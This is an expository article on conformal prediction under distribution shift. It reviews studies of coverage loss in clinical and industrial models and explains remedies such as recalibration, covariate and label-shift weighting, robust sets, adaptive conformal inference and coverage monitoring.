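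How far coverage falls below its target on new data can depend on the target. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four wrappers on pancreatic tumours from a different cohort. With a 95% target, none had coverage much above 85%, but with an 80% target, all four had at least 81%. Even at the higher target, nearly all the prediction sets contained a single label, so coverage could not rise far above the classifier's accuracy on the new tumours.

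Coverage can also hold because the predictions are very cautious. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) took models that use tumour images to estimate a lower bound on how long a patient will survive, and applied them to a different collection of cancer patients. Estimated coverage was between 96% and 101% for three cancers. An estimate can exceed 100% because the method gives some patients extra weight to compensate for those whose follow-up ended early. For one type of lung cancer, the typical bound was only 54 days, compared with 120 days after calibration on local patients. The coverage estimate for a cancer of the uterus lining is based on just 10 deaths or other recorded events.

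*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) helps to identify the cause of such losses. It tested sepsis models based on gene activity in four groups of patients, leaving each group out of training in turn. Coverage varied widely around the 90% target, but returned to nearly 90% when the researchers set the threshold with labelled patients from the group under test. The old threshold had therefore caused the variation, since the models were the same in both cases.

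Coverage also depends on how far the new cases lie from the old ones. In *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, Han, Shao and colleagues (2026) predicted the temperature at which a polymer changes from glassy to rubbery, using data on 7,367 polymers. With a 90% target, coverage was 89.9% on randomly held-out polymers, 68.3% on chemical families absent from training, and 21.4% on polymers whose temperatures were all above the training range. The model in the last test was a random forest, which averages the outcomes of its training cases and so cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data. A hospital that tests a wrapper only on randomly held-out patients of its own is running the equivalent of the first test, the easiest of the three.

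### Ninety per cent across 82 hospitals

A larger study of hospitals found good coverage on average, but with serious gaps. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals in GOSSIS, a dataset derived from eICU. Its models predicted death in hospital from the first day's data. They were trained, calibrated and tested on different hospitals, and the experiment was repeated with ten different allocations. With a single threshold for all patients, average coverage at the unseen hospitals was between 89.5% and 89.8% for all three types of model. Calibrating on several hospitals probably helped, because the threshold then reflected some of the differences between hospitals.

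The gaps appeared when the researchers grouped patients by which measurements were missing from their records. In a conference version of the study, You, Ou and Shi report 90% coverage overall but only 82% in a subgroup with few missing measurements. They suggest that the subgroup's scores may already differ from other patients' in the calibration data, or may change from one hospital to the next. Mondrian calibration removes the first cause but not the second. The 82% therefore can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone.

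Averaging over hospitals can also hide errors. You et al. construct an example with two hospitals and two groups of patients, in which each group has 90% coverage overall. At the first hospital, coverage is 80% for one group and 100% for the other, and at the second hospital it is the reverse. Someone who looked only at the pooled results would miss that each group has just 80% coverage at one of the hospitals.

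The widest gap was between patients who died and patients who survived. With XGBoost, the prediction sets included death for only 15.5% of the patients who died, while 97.1% of survivors had a set that included survival. Overall coverage stayed near 90% because at most 11% of patients died in any of the ten test samples. This gap doesn't require any change in the data, but it makes the wrapper fragile if mortality changes. At a hospital where 20% of patients died, the label-shift formula gives coverage of

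0.8 × 97.1% + 0.2 × 15.5% = 81%.

Logistic regression ranked patients by risk almost as well as XGBoost and had almost the same overall coverage, but its coverage was similar for deaths (88.8%) and survivors (89.7%), so a change in mortality alone would hardly affect its overall coverage. One difference from XGBoost is that the researchers gave deaths extra weight when they trained the logistic regression.

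### One pandemic, eight different losses

The hospital studies differ in their models, data and type of change, so it is hard to tell from them why one wrapper fails and another does not. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) held more of these conditions constant.

 

Lee trained classifiers on sales-order records from a supply-chain dataset to fill in eight fields, such as the payment terms or the sales office. All eight were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calibrated adaptive prediction sets on orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. Each result below is an average over 50 training runs with a 90% coverage target. The last column gives the share of the model's predictions that its most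 important feature accounts for.

| Predicted field | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards | Loss in points | Share of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 29% |
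| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 24% |
| Delivery terms (per order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 43% |

Random variation in the calibration sample cannot explain these losses, because every calibration set had more than 35,000 cases. When Lee repeated the experiment on orders from 2018 and 2019, no field lost more than 2 points.

Standard shift detectors did not distinguish the tasks with severe coverage loss from the harmless cases. Lee tried three, one of which trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. All three detected a change in all eight tasks, and signal strength was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (a rank correlation of at most 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match). These detectors measure how much the data have changed, but not whether the model relies on the parts that changed. With so many records, they also react to tiny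 differences. For one detector, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, while the usual alarm level is 0.1, so a company using the usual level might have had fewer alarms.

In the three worst tasks, the models' probabilities became more concentrated on a few labels after the data changed, so the models looked more certain even as coverage fell sharply.

### Reliance on one feature

The top feature's share of the prediction predicted the losses much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Lee measured this share with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. To see why the share matters, suppose the top feature supplies a share C of the probability for each label, and the other features supply the rest. After the change, the top feature takes unfamiliar values and gives the true label no probability, while the other features still give it 0.6. The model's probability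 for the true label is then (1 − C) × 0.6. A wrapper with a cut-off of 0.25 keeps the true label in the set if C is 0.2, because the probability is 0.48, but drops it if C is 0.6, because the probability is 0.24. Lee proves a similar result for adaptive prediction sets, under the same simplified assumption about how the features combine.

Relying heavily on one feature harms coverage only if that feature changes. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the sales document number, and the old and new data had only 2% of its values in common. The sales-office model relied heavily on the sales organisation, where the overlap was 61%, and lost almost no coverage.

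Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable when its top feature accounts for more than 40%, but chose that cut-off after looking at these eight tasks. Eight further datasets raised the correlation slightly, to 0.85. Four of them contained no real change, so coverage would have held whatever the rule predicted. Among the other four, the rule correctly flagged a forest-cover model that lost 82 points and correctly passed two others. It missed a network-intrusion model whose top feature accounted for only 21%. That model lost 16 points on average and more than 70 in its worst training run.

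The rule also depends on the type of model. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.55 for two other boosted-tree programs, 0.43 for a neural network, and 0.30 for random forests, but with only eight tasks, none of these is statistically significant. The neural network lost 78 and 61 points on two tasks where its top feature had a share of only 28%. Even boosted-tree programs had their large losses on different tasks. On shipping condition, Lee's main program lost 72 points and its rival CatBoost lost 1, while on shipping point, Lee's program lost 18.5 and CatBoost lost 62.

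A hospital can still ask the vendor which input matters most and whether the hospital records it in the same way as the hospitals that supplied the training data. A worrying answer is a reason to test the model further, but a low share does not rule out a problem.

Counting how many local patients have outcomes outside their intervals is a more direct test, and a small sample is enough to reveal a severe failure. If true coverage is 90%, the chance of six or more misses among 20 patients is about 1%. With coverage as low as in the Boston test, there would be about 15 misses. Smaller losses are harder to detect. A hospital needs roughly 400 patients with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 86%, and for an outcome such as five-year survival, collecting those data would take years.

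## Can a wrapper be repaired for changed data?

When the data change, the most dependable way for a hospital to restore a wrapper's coverage is to recalibrate it on labelled cases from the new population. Without new labels, the hospital can still restore coverage if it can justify an assumption about what has changed. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption, and coverage can fall again if the assumption is wrong.

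### Recalibrating on local cases

To recalibrate, the hospital keeps the model and repeats the calibration step with labelled patients from the new population, which gives a new threshold. Suppose a new insulin has increased the spread of the glucose model's errors by half, so the old margin of 22 mg/dL covers only 73% of patients. With plenty of new cases, the recalibrated margin is 33 mg/dL and coverage returns to 90%. The ordinary guarantee applies again because new patients are exchangeable with the new calibration cases, and the hospital doesn't have to know what changed.

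Adding the new cases to the old ones is a poor substitute. If the hospital pools 100 new patients with 900 from before the change, the margin rises only to about 23 mg/dL, and the intervals cover about 75% of new patients.

Recalibration doesn't make the model more accurate, so patients get wider intervals. Retraining could narrow them, but it requires more labels and access to the model. Lee retrained models on the sales-order data and recovered 19 points of the coverage lost in the pandemic. That result came from a single run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

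### Reweighting the old cases

A hospital without outcome data for its own patients may still know how they differ from the calibration patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses that knowledge to weight each calibration case. The weight is the frequency of that kind of patient at the new site divided by the frequency at the old one.

Suppose a calibration set has 80 young and 20 elderly patients, and the new site has the reverse mix. Each young patient gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each elderly patient a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After weighting, the 80 young patients count as 20 and the 20 elderly patients count as 80.

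The new patient also gets a weight, and her score is set to infinity because her error is unknown. If she is elderly, her weight is 4 and the total is 100 + 4 = 104. The threshold is the smallest score for which the cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, or 93.6. The cases above it therefore hold at most 10.4, including her 4. That leaves at most 6.4 for calibration cases above the threshold, so at most one of them can be elderly.

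Suppose the ten largest errors are 44, 38, 34, 31, 29, 27, 26, 25, 24 and 22 mg/dL, all from elderly patients. The unweighted margin is 22. The weighted margin is 38 for an elderly patient and 34 for a young patient, whose own weight is 0.25.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see the 100 calibration patients and the new patient together without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each of the 101 is equally likely to be the new one. After the change in mix, an elderly patient is 16 times as likely as a young one to be the new one, because 4/0.25 = 16. The weights account for these unequal chances, so coverage at the new site is again at least 90% on average. This requires correct weights, an unchanged relation between outcome and inputs, and a calibration population that includes every kind of patient found at the new site.

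Weighting makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 / 325 ≈ 31.

Coverage therefore varies between calibrations about as much as it would with 31 unweighted cases.

With only two known groups, the hospital could calibrate young and elderly patients separately and get 90% coverage in each group, whatever the mix. Weighting is more useful when patients differ in many measurements at once. The hospital can then train a classifier to distinguish new-site patients from old-site patients using inputs alone. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of coming from the new site, her weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

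Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a covariate shift by drawing some test cases more often than others. Coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The test was favourable because there were only five features and the simulated shift met the method's assumptions exactly.

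### When the weights are wrong

Suppose the hospital believes that the new site has equal numbers of young and elderly patients, when 80% are elderly. The weights become 0.625 and 2.5. If errors among young patients are always below 22 mg/dL, the expected results are:

| Weights for young and elderly cases | Margin for a young patient | Margin for an elderly patient | Coverage at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
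| None | 22 | 22 | 62% |
| 0.625 and 2.5 (wrong) | 31 | 31 | 85% |
| 0.25 and 4 (correct) | 34 | 38 | 92% |

The wrong weights restore most of the lost coverage here, but the guaranteed minimum is much lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a proof by Lihua Lei and Candès that the loss of coverage is at most half the absolute error in the weights, averaged over the old population. In this example the limit is ½ × (0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.5), or 30 points, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 60%.

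A different problem arises when the new site treats a kind of patient who never appears in the calibration set, such as children. The correct weight for a child is then infinite, and so is her interval. In the example above, any patient whose weight exceeds about 11 gets an infinite interval, because her weight alone is more than 10% of the total. An infinite interval is right when the calibration data contain almost nobody like her, and staff can treat it as a refusal to predict. But this safeguard works only if the weights reflect the difference. If children make up 10% of patients and the weights don't account for them, overall coverage could drop to 81% even if coverage for everyone else is 90%.

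Estimation errors can also make weights infinite. In the wing-section test, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a case came from the new data. Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which kept every weight finite.

Like the ordinary guarantee, the guarantee for weighted intervals holds on average over calibration sets. A guarantee for the hospital's one calibration set needs many more cases. With weights of up to 4, one of Pournaderi's formulas needs at least about 1,100 cases to give a finite interval at 95% coverage and 95% confidence. An earlier method randomly discards calibration cases until the rest resemble the new population. It would keep about 25 of the 100 cases in the example, and two analysts with the same data could get different intervals.

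Large weights matter less when they apply to few patients. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one, so its members have weights of about 21. Older limits effectively divide the calibration set's size by 21. Pournaderi shows that for 95% coverage the relevant figure is the average weight among the 5% of new patients with the largest weights, which is 5.2.

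### When the mix of diagnoses changes

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider the label shift assumption reasonable where diseases cause symptoms, because a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. If 20% of lesions are malignant in the calibration set and 60% are malignant at a cancer centre, malignant cases get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and benign cases get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Because a new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the wrapper tests each candidate label with that label's weight.

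The cancer centre can estimate what share of its lesions are malignant without labelling any of them. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones in the old data, and flags 62% of all lesions at the centre. If m is the malignant share, then 0.9m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.62, so m is 0.6. This is usually easier than estimating weights for covariate shift, because it requires only one number for each diagnosis.

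The same weights can correct a probability. A lesion with a 30% chance of being malignant at the old clinic has a chance of

(3 × 0.3) / (3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 72%

at the cancer centre. A doctor who used the uncorrected 30% would greatly underestimate the risk.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested reweighted prediction sets on a wine-quality dataset after changing the shares of three quality classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Correct weights brought coverage close to the target, and estimated weights did slightly worse. With estimated weights, the coverage guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) instead computes a range for each weight and builds sets that allow for the whole range.

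Calibrating each diagnosis separately avoids the weights altogether, because its guarantee holds under any mix of diagnoses, but the sets can be larger.

Both approaches fail if the diseases also look different at the new site. Suppose the share of malignant lesions is still 20%, but a new camera makes the classifier flag 30% of benign lesions instead of 20%. It now flags 42% of all lesions, so the hospital would estimate that 31% are malignant. The weights would correct for a change in prevalence that never happened, but not for the effect of the camera.

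### Four procedures compared on pancreatic tumours

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* contains a direct comparison of weighting and recalibration. The researchers trained a classifier on 140 pancreatic tumours to distinguish two subtypes, then applied it to 150 tumours from another collection. They used four wrappers:

- split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each subtype
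- a weighted version of it
- CV+, which scores each calibration case with a model trained on the others
- conformal risk control, which limits an average loss and here amounts to split conformal prediction with one threshold for both subtypes

With a 95% target, coverage was 84.7%, 84.7%, 78.0% and 85.3% respectively. Weighting changed nothing at the 95% and 90% targets. With an 80% target, coverage was at least 81% for all four according to the paper's text, but only 70.7% for CV+ in its results table.

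The researchers attribute the shortfall to differences between the collections, but another likely cause is the small calibration set, which held 21 tumours, only nine of them from the rarer subtype. The standard formula needs at least 19 cases to give a finite 95% threshold. The researchers used a plain quantile without the "+ 1", so the threshold for the rarer subtype could be no higher than the largest of its nine scores. If no scores are tied, that threshold covers at most 90% of the subtype on average, even when the data haven't changed. Weighting the scores cannot raise the threshold above the largest one either.

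Conformal risk control did use the standard formula, and its result is better evidence of a real shift. Chance alone would reduce its coverage to 85% or less in only about 4% of calibrations. The researchers also enlarged the calibration set to 70 tumours, which gave coverage of 93.3%, 82.0% and 76.7% at targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. They conclude that the shift was the main cause of the low coverage, but sampling alone gives such figures a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the test is inconclusive.

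Recalibrating on 37 tumours from the second collection restored coverage at every target. The table gives averages over 20 random divisions, and "referred" means that the set contained both subtypes or neither:

| Target | Split conformal coverage | Referred | Risk control coverage | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.4% | 61% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 50% | 91.5% | 26% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 7% | 81.6% | 5% |

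At the 95% target, most tumours were referred to an expert, partly because there were only 37 local cases. With so few, the single 95% threshold is the largest score, so coverage exceeds the target and more sets contain both subtypes. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the subtypes among the 37, so it is unclear how many cases were used to set each subtype's separate threshold. More local labels would probably reduce referrals, but the classifier's accuracy limits how far they can fall.

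### Allowing for any shift up to a chosen size

A hospital may expect its data to change without knowing how. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrate prediction sets at a higher coverage rate than the target, so that the sets keep their target coverage under every shift up to a chosen size.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which predicts whether a running system will break its rules, includes the formula for total variation distance. Because coverage can fall by no more than this distance, a hospital that wants 90% coverage after a shift of 0.05 uses the 95% threshold. If the glucose model's errors follow a bell curve, the margins are:

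| Largest shift allowed for | Threshold used | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 22 mg/dL |
| 0.05 | 95% | 26 mg/dL |
| 0.08 | 98% | 31 mg/dL |
| 0.10 or more | 100% | infinite |

The new insulin on the glucose ward reduced coverage from 90% to 73%, so the shift was at least 0.17. A robust interval of this kind would have to be infinite, whereas recalibration needs a margin of only 33 mg/dL. The robust method must protect against the worst possible change of a given size, while recalibration corrects only for the change that occurred. Cauchois and colleagues measure shifts in other ways, such as the chi-squared divergence, which keep the threshold below 100%, but it can still be so high that few hospitals have enough cases to estimate it.

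The hospital also has to choose how large a shift to allow for before it sees any new outcomes. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for sizeable groups of patients with unusually large errors, then setting a threshold that covers those groups. They reason that future data could plausibly differ from the present average as much as present groups do. They call the method heuristic, and the old data can't rule out a larger change. If the true shift is larger than the hospital allowed for, coverage declines gradually. A hospital that allowed for a shift of 0.05 and faced one of 0.12 would still have at least 83% coverage.

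*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that this approach does not distinguish a change in the patients from a change in how outcomes depend on their features. A hospital can often measure the change in patients from unlabelled data. It could correct for that change with weights and reserve the robust allowance for the other, which would usually make the prediction sets smaller.

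### Adjusting after every outcome

Where outcomes keep arriving, the wrapper can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error rate after each case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used for case t, and err(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. The step size γ (gamma) controls how fast the rate moves. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the first few steps might be:

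| Forecast | Error rate used | Result | Next error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | missed | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | missed | 0.0910 |
| 3 | 0.0910 | covered | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | missed | 0.0870 |

A miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a covered case raises the rate by 0.0005. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

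(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof relies on α(t) staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If α(t) falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α(t) rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α(t) falls. This bound also limits the accumulated difference between actual and intended misses, so the average difference shrinks as T grows.

With the values above, the limit is 181/T, so it guarantees nothing for the first 181 cases. It allows an error of 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and falls below 2 points only after about 9,050 cases, or about a month for a sensor that produces a forecast every five minutes.

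Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive wrapper on daily forecasts of stock-price volatility. A fixed wrapper fell well short of its 90% target at times, as with shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive wrapper's coverage stayed within normal chance variation. They showed results for four stocks chosen because the fixed wrapper had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive wrapper did well on all 12 they examined. Each coverage figure was an average over 500 trading days, which could hide a few weeks of poor coverage.

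A good long-run average does not protect the patients treated just after a change, because later patients can bring the average back towards 90%. When the new insulin cuts coverage to 73%, the wrapper's error-rate setting has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.014 to restore 90% coverage. If the ward keeps its old calibration errors and uses a step size of 0.005, coverage takes about 140 forecasts on average to reach 85% and 200 to reach 88%. By then there have been about 16 more misses than the stated rate allows.

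A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes the intervals erratic. With γ at 0.05, three misses in a row take the error rate from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven patients get infinite intervals. The best value depends on how fast the data are changing, which nobody knows in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address this problem, some of which run several step sizes side by side and favour those that have recently worked best.

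Late outcomes are a more basic obstacle in medicine. A half-hour glucose forecast can be checked almost at once, but a model of five-year survival would give patients intervals for five years before it had a full set of outcomes to learn from. Selectively recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. If nurses take a blood sample only when they are worried, the recorded misses come from an unusual group, and the update corrects for that group's error rate. Even when an update restores coverage, the wider sets can be much less useful, as Lee found with adaptive inference after a severe shift.

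### Monitoring coverage in use

If a hospital doesn't update its wrapper automatically, it needs to know when to recalibrate. It can count how often outcomes fall outside the intervals, but testing that count every week at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year.

A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating monitoring as a series of fair bets. Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the idea in 2003. A simplified version starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the miss rate is above 10%. Each miss doubles the money, and each covered case multiplies it by 8/9. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bets are fair. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so staff can check it as often as they like, raise an alarm at 20 units, and keep the lifetime risk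 of a false alarm to at most 5%.

If coverage falls to 73% at the start of monitoring, this bet reaches 20 units after about 30 patients. It would probably never detect a fall to 86%, because the money tends to shrink. A more cautious bet, which multiplies the money by 1.4 after a miss, would detect that fall after almost 400 patients.

The full method bets on the rank of each new score among all the scores so far. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so a run of unusually high or low ranks is evidence of a change, even if coverage at the 90% threshold hasn't changed. The simplified bet assumes that true coverage started at 90%, so an unlucky calibration can also trigger it even if the data haven't changed, although the hospital would want to know about that too.

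Another problem is that long stable periods delay detection. After 1,000 patients with normal coverage, the simplified bet has lost almost all its money, so detecting a fall in coverage to 73% would take nearly 400 patients instead of 30. Hospitals can restart the bet regularly, but they will then get occasional false alarms over the years.

All these checks need outcome data. Monitoring the inputs doesn't, but the shift detectors in Lee's study raised the same alarm for harmless changes as for severe ones.

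### Why every repair needs labels or an assumption

Suppose a hospital has measurements from 10,000 patients at a new site but no outcomes. Glucose may depend on the measurements as it did before, in which case the right 90% interval for a forecast of 80 mg/dL is still 58 to 102. Or a local drug, missing from the records, may lower everyone's glucose by 40, in which case the right interval is 18 to 62. The measurements and forecasts are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same interval. To have 90% coverage either way, that interval must include most of the range from 18 to 102. If the hospital assumes no limit on how the relation between measurements and glucose may have changed, the interval must include almost every possible value. Podkopaev and Ramdas call meaningful reasoning about uncertainty "hopeless" without some information about the type of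 shift.

Weighting for covariate shift assumes that the relation between measurements and glucose is unchanged, which rules out a drug that changes it. Label-shift weighting assumes that each disease produces the same pattern of measurements as before, and robust prediction sets assume a limit on the size of the change. Data from more unlabelled patients can improve the estimated weights but cannot show whether these assumptions are true.

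Local labels can reveal the drug's effect, because the forecasts would be about 40 mg/dL too high. After recalibration on those labels, the guarantee holds only while later patients resemble the labelled ones. Adaptive inference drops even that assumption, but it needs a continuing supply of outcomes and guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. A hospital that plans to rely on weights should therefore still label a few dozen local patients before the intervals affect anyone's care.

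## What does a wrapper miss when it sees only the model's output?

A wrapper that uses only the model's output can't detect anything unusual about a patient unless the output reflects it. It gives two patients with the same output the same interval, even if one of them resembles nobody in the training data. To tell them apart, a hospital needs either a model that produces its own uncertainty estimate or a wrapper that also examines the input.

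### Same output, same prediction set

Let x be a patient's data, f(x) the model's output and y a candidate outcome. The two simplest nonconformity scores, the absolute error and 1 − p(y), both have the form

s(x, y) = g(f(x), y),

where g is a fixed rule. The wrapper keeps every y whose score is no larger than the threshold. Since x affects the score only through f(x), two patients with the same f(x) get exactly the same set. More calibration cases would not separate them, because any new threshold would also apply to both.

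Suppose a network classifies slides of lung tumours as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. For a typical adenocarcinoma, it gives probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Someone then submits a bladder tumour by mistake, and the network gives the same probabilities. A wrapper that keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25 returns a prediction set containing only "adenocarcinoma" for both slides. The network has no label for bladder tumours and its probabilities must add up to 1, so 0.97 means only that the tissue looks much more like one lung cancer than the other. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the bladder slide because it isn't exchangeable with the calibration slides, but the pathologist can't tell that from the prediction set.

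Some of the missing information is lost in the network's last step, called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, so it discards their overall level, and higher scores often mean that the input resembles the training data. Scores of 10 and 5 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do scores of 2 and −3. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovers this information with a measure called negative free energy. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which is about 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. In one example, a network gave its first choice a probability of 1.0 for one photograph and 0.998 for another. The first choice was correct for the first photograph, but the network ranked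 the second photograph's true label 27th. The negative free energy was 32.5 for the first photograph and 14.1 for the second.

The researchers used this measure to lengthen prediction sets for unfamiliar inputs. They tested it on a network trained to recognise 100 categories of image, using photographs of scenes from another collection as the unfamiliar inputs. With a 90% target, ordinary adaptive prediction sets averaged 3.2 labels on familiar images and 6.2 on unfamiliar ones. A version that penalises long sets averaged 3.1 and 3.7. Adding free energy raised the averages on unfamiliar images to 86.8 for the ordinary version and 5.5 for the penalised one, while sets for familiar images stayed the same length. A user would notice a set of 87 labels out of 100 but might miss the warning in a set of five or six. The method also requires the raw scores, so a hospital can't apply it to a product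 that displays only probabilities.

Prediction sets built only from a model's output can still give some warning of unfamiliar inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier for short-lived astronomical events such as exploding stars. It reports that, with a 90% coverage target, 89% of familiar inputs and 77.5% of unfamiliar ones got a single label. But with an 80% target, 40% of the unfamiliar inputs got an empty set, which would prompt an astronomer to look again.

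Angelopoulos and Bates note that a nonconformity score can be any function of the input and the label. The limit therefore comes from the choice of score, not from conformal prediction itself.

### Uncertainty from inside the model

In-model uncertainty comes from the predictor's own design or training. Three methods are common:

- **Deep ensembles.** Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting values, then average their answers. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones.
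- **Dropout sampling.** The software runs one network several times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.
- **Bayesian neural networks.** Each weight in the network has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The software draws several sets of weights and compares their answers. The exact distribution is too hard to compute for a large network, so developers use approximations such as variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it.

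Suppose five neural networks forecast glucose levels of 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 mg/dL for one patient, and 50, 65, 80, 95 and 110 for another. Both averages are 80, so a wrapper that receives only the average gives both patients the same interval of 58 to 102. The spread of the forecasts shows that the second patient needs a wider interval.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on images, text and advertising data. They distorted two collections of photographs in 16 ways, each at five intensities. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its accuracy. As the distortion grew, accuracy and calibration got worse.

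Ensembles of ten networks had the lowest calibration error under the stronger distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain the advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion. Temperature scaling fitted its single correction to undistorted images. It worked well on those, but its calibration error rose markedly as the distortion increased.

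When the researchers rotated or shifted handwritten digits by a large amount, variational inference gave far better probabilities than ensembles or any other method. Its network was the least accurate on unaltered images, however. When the digit networks received images from an entirely different collection, most methods still gave confident answers. In-model uncertainty estimates can therefore fail as the tumour classifier did, though less often.

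None of these methods guarantees coverage, because the spread between answers measures disagreement rather than error. If all five glucose networks were trained on readings from a meter that reads 15 mg/dL too high, their predictions can be close together and all be wrong. A Bayesian network's probabilities are right only if its assumptions suit the data and the approximation is good.

A wrapper can guarantee at least 90% marginal coverage for exchangeable patients by dividing each calibration error by a typical error size that grows with the ensemble's spread. The guarantee holds even if the spread predicts error poorly. But the hospital needs the ensemble members' separate predictions, and it cannot build an ensemble from a sealed product that gives only one forecast.

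### Modelling the errors instead of the patient

A hospital can apply Bayesian methods to the errors of a sealed model. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, EPICSCORE, in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*. They show that standard conformal intervals can be misleadingly narrow where training data are scarce, because the usual scores account for noise in the outcome but not for a lack of knowledge.

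EPICSCORE divides the calibration set in two. It fits a Bayesian model on the first part to predict a range of possible errors for each kind of patient, which is wider where there are few cases. It then converts each actual error in the second part into a percentile of the errors predicted for that patient, and takes the k-th smallest percentile as the threshold. If the threshold is the 92nd percentile, each new patient's margin is the 92nd percentile of her own predicted errors. That might be 20 mg/dL for a common kind of patient and 45 for a rare one.

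The marginal guarantee still holds whichever Bayesian model the hospital chooses. But for a patient unlike anyone in the calibration set, the interval's width depends almost entirely on that model's assumptions, because there are no similar cases to check it against.

A simpler approach is to check how well the base model did on similar cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) measures the share of an image's 50 nearest neighbours that the model classified correctly. In a test where 10% of the images were distorted, standard conformal sets reached 90% coverage overall but fell below that on images whose neighbours the model often got wrong. The paper's own methods had higher coverage on those images, and their sets were no larger on average.

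### The Fraunhofer Uncertainty Wrapper

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany developed a wrapper that examines the conditions under which the model is working. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced it with the example of traffic-sign recognition. The wrapper gives each answer an upper limit on the probability that the answer is wrong, rather than an interval or a set.

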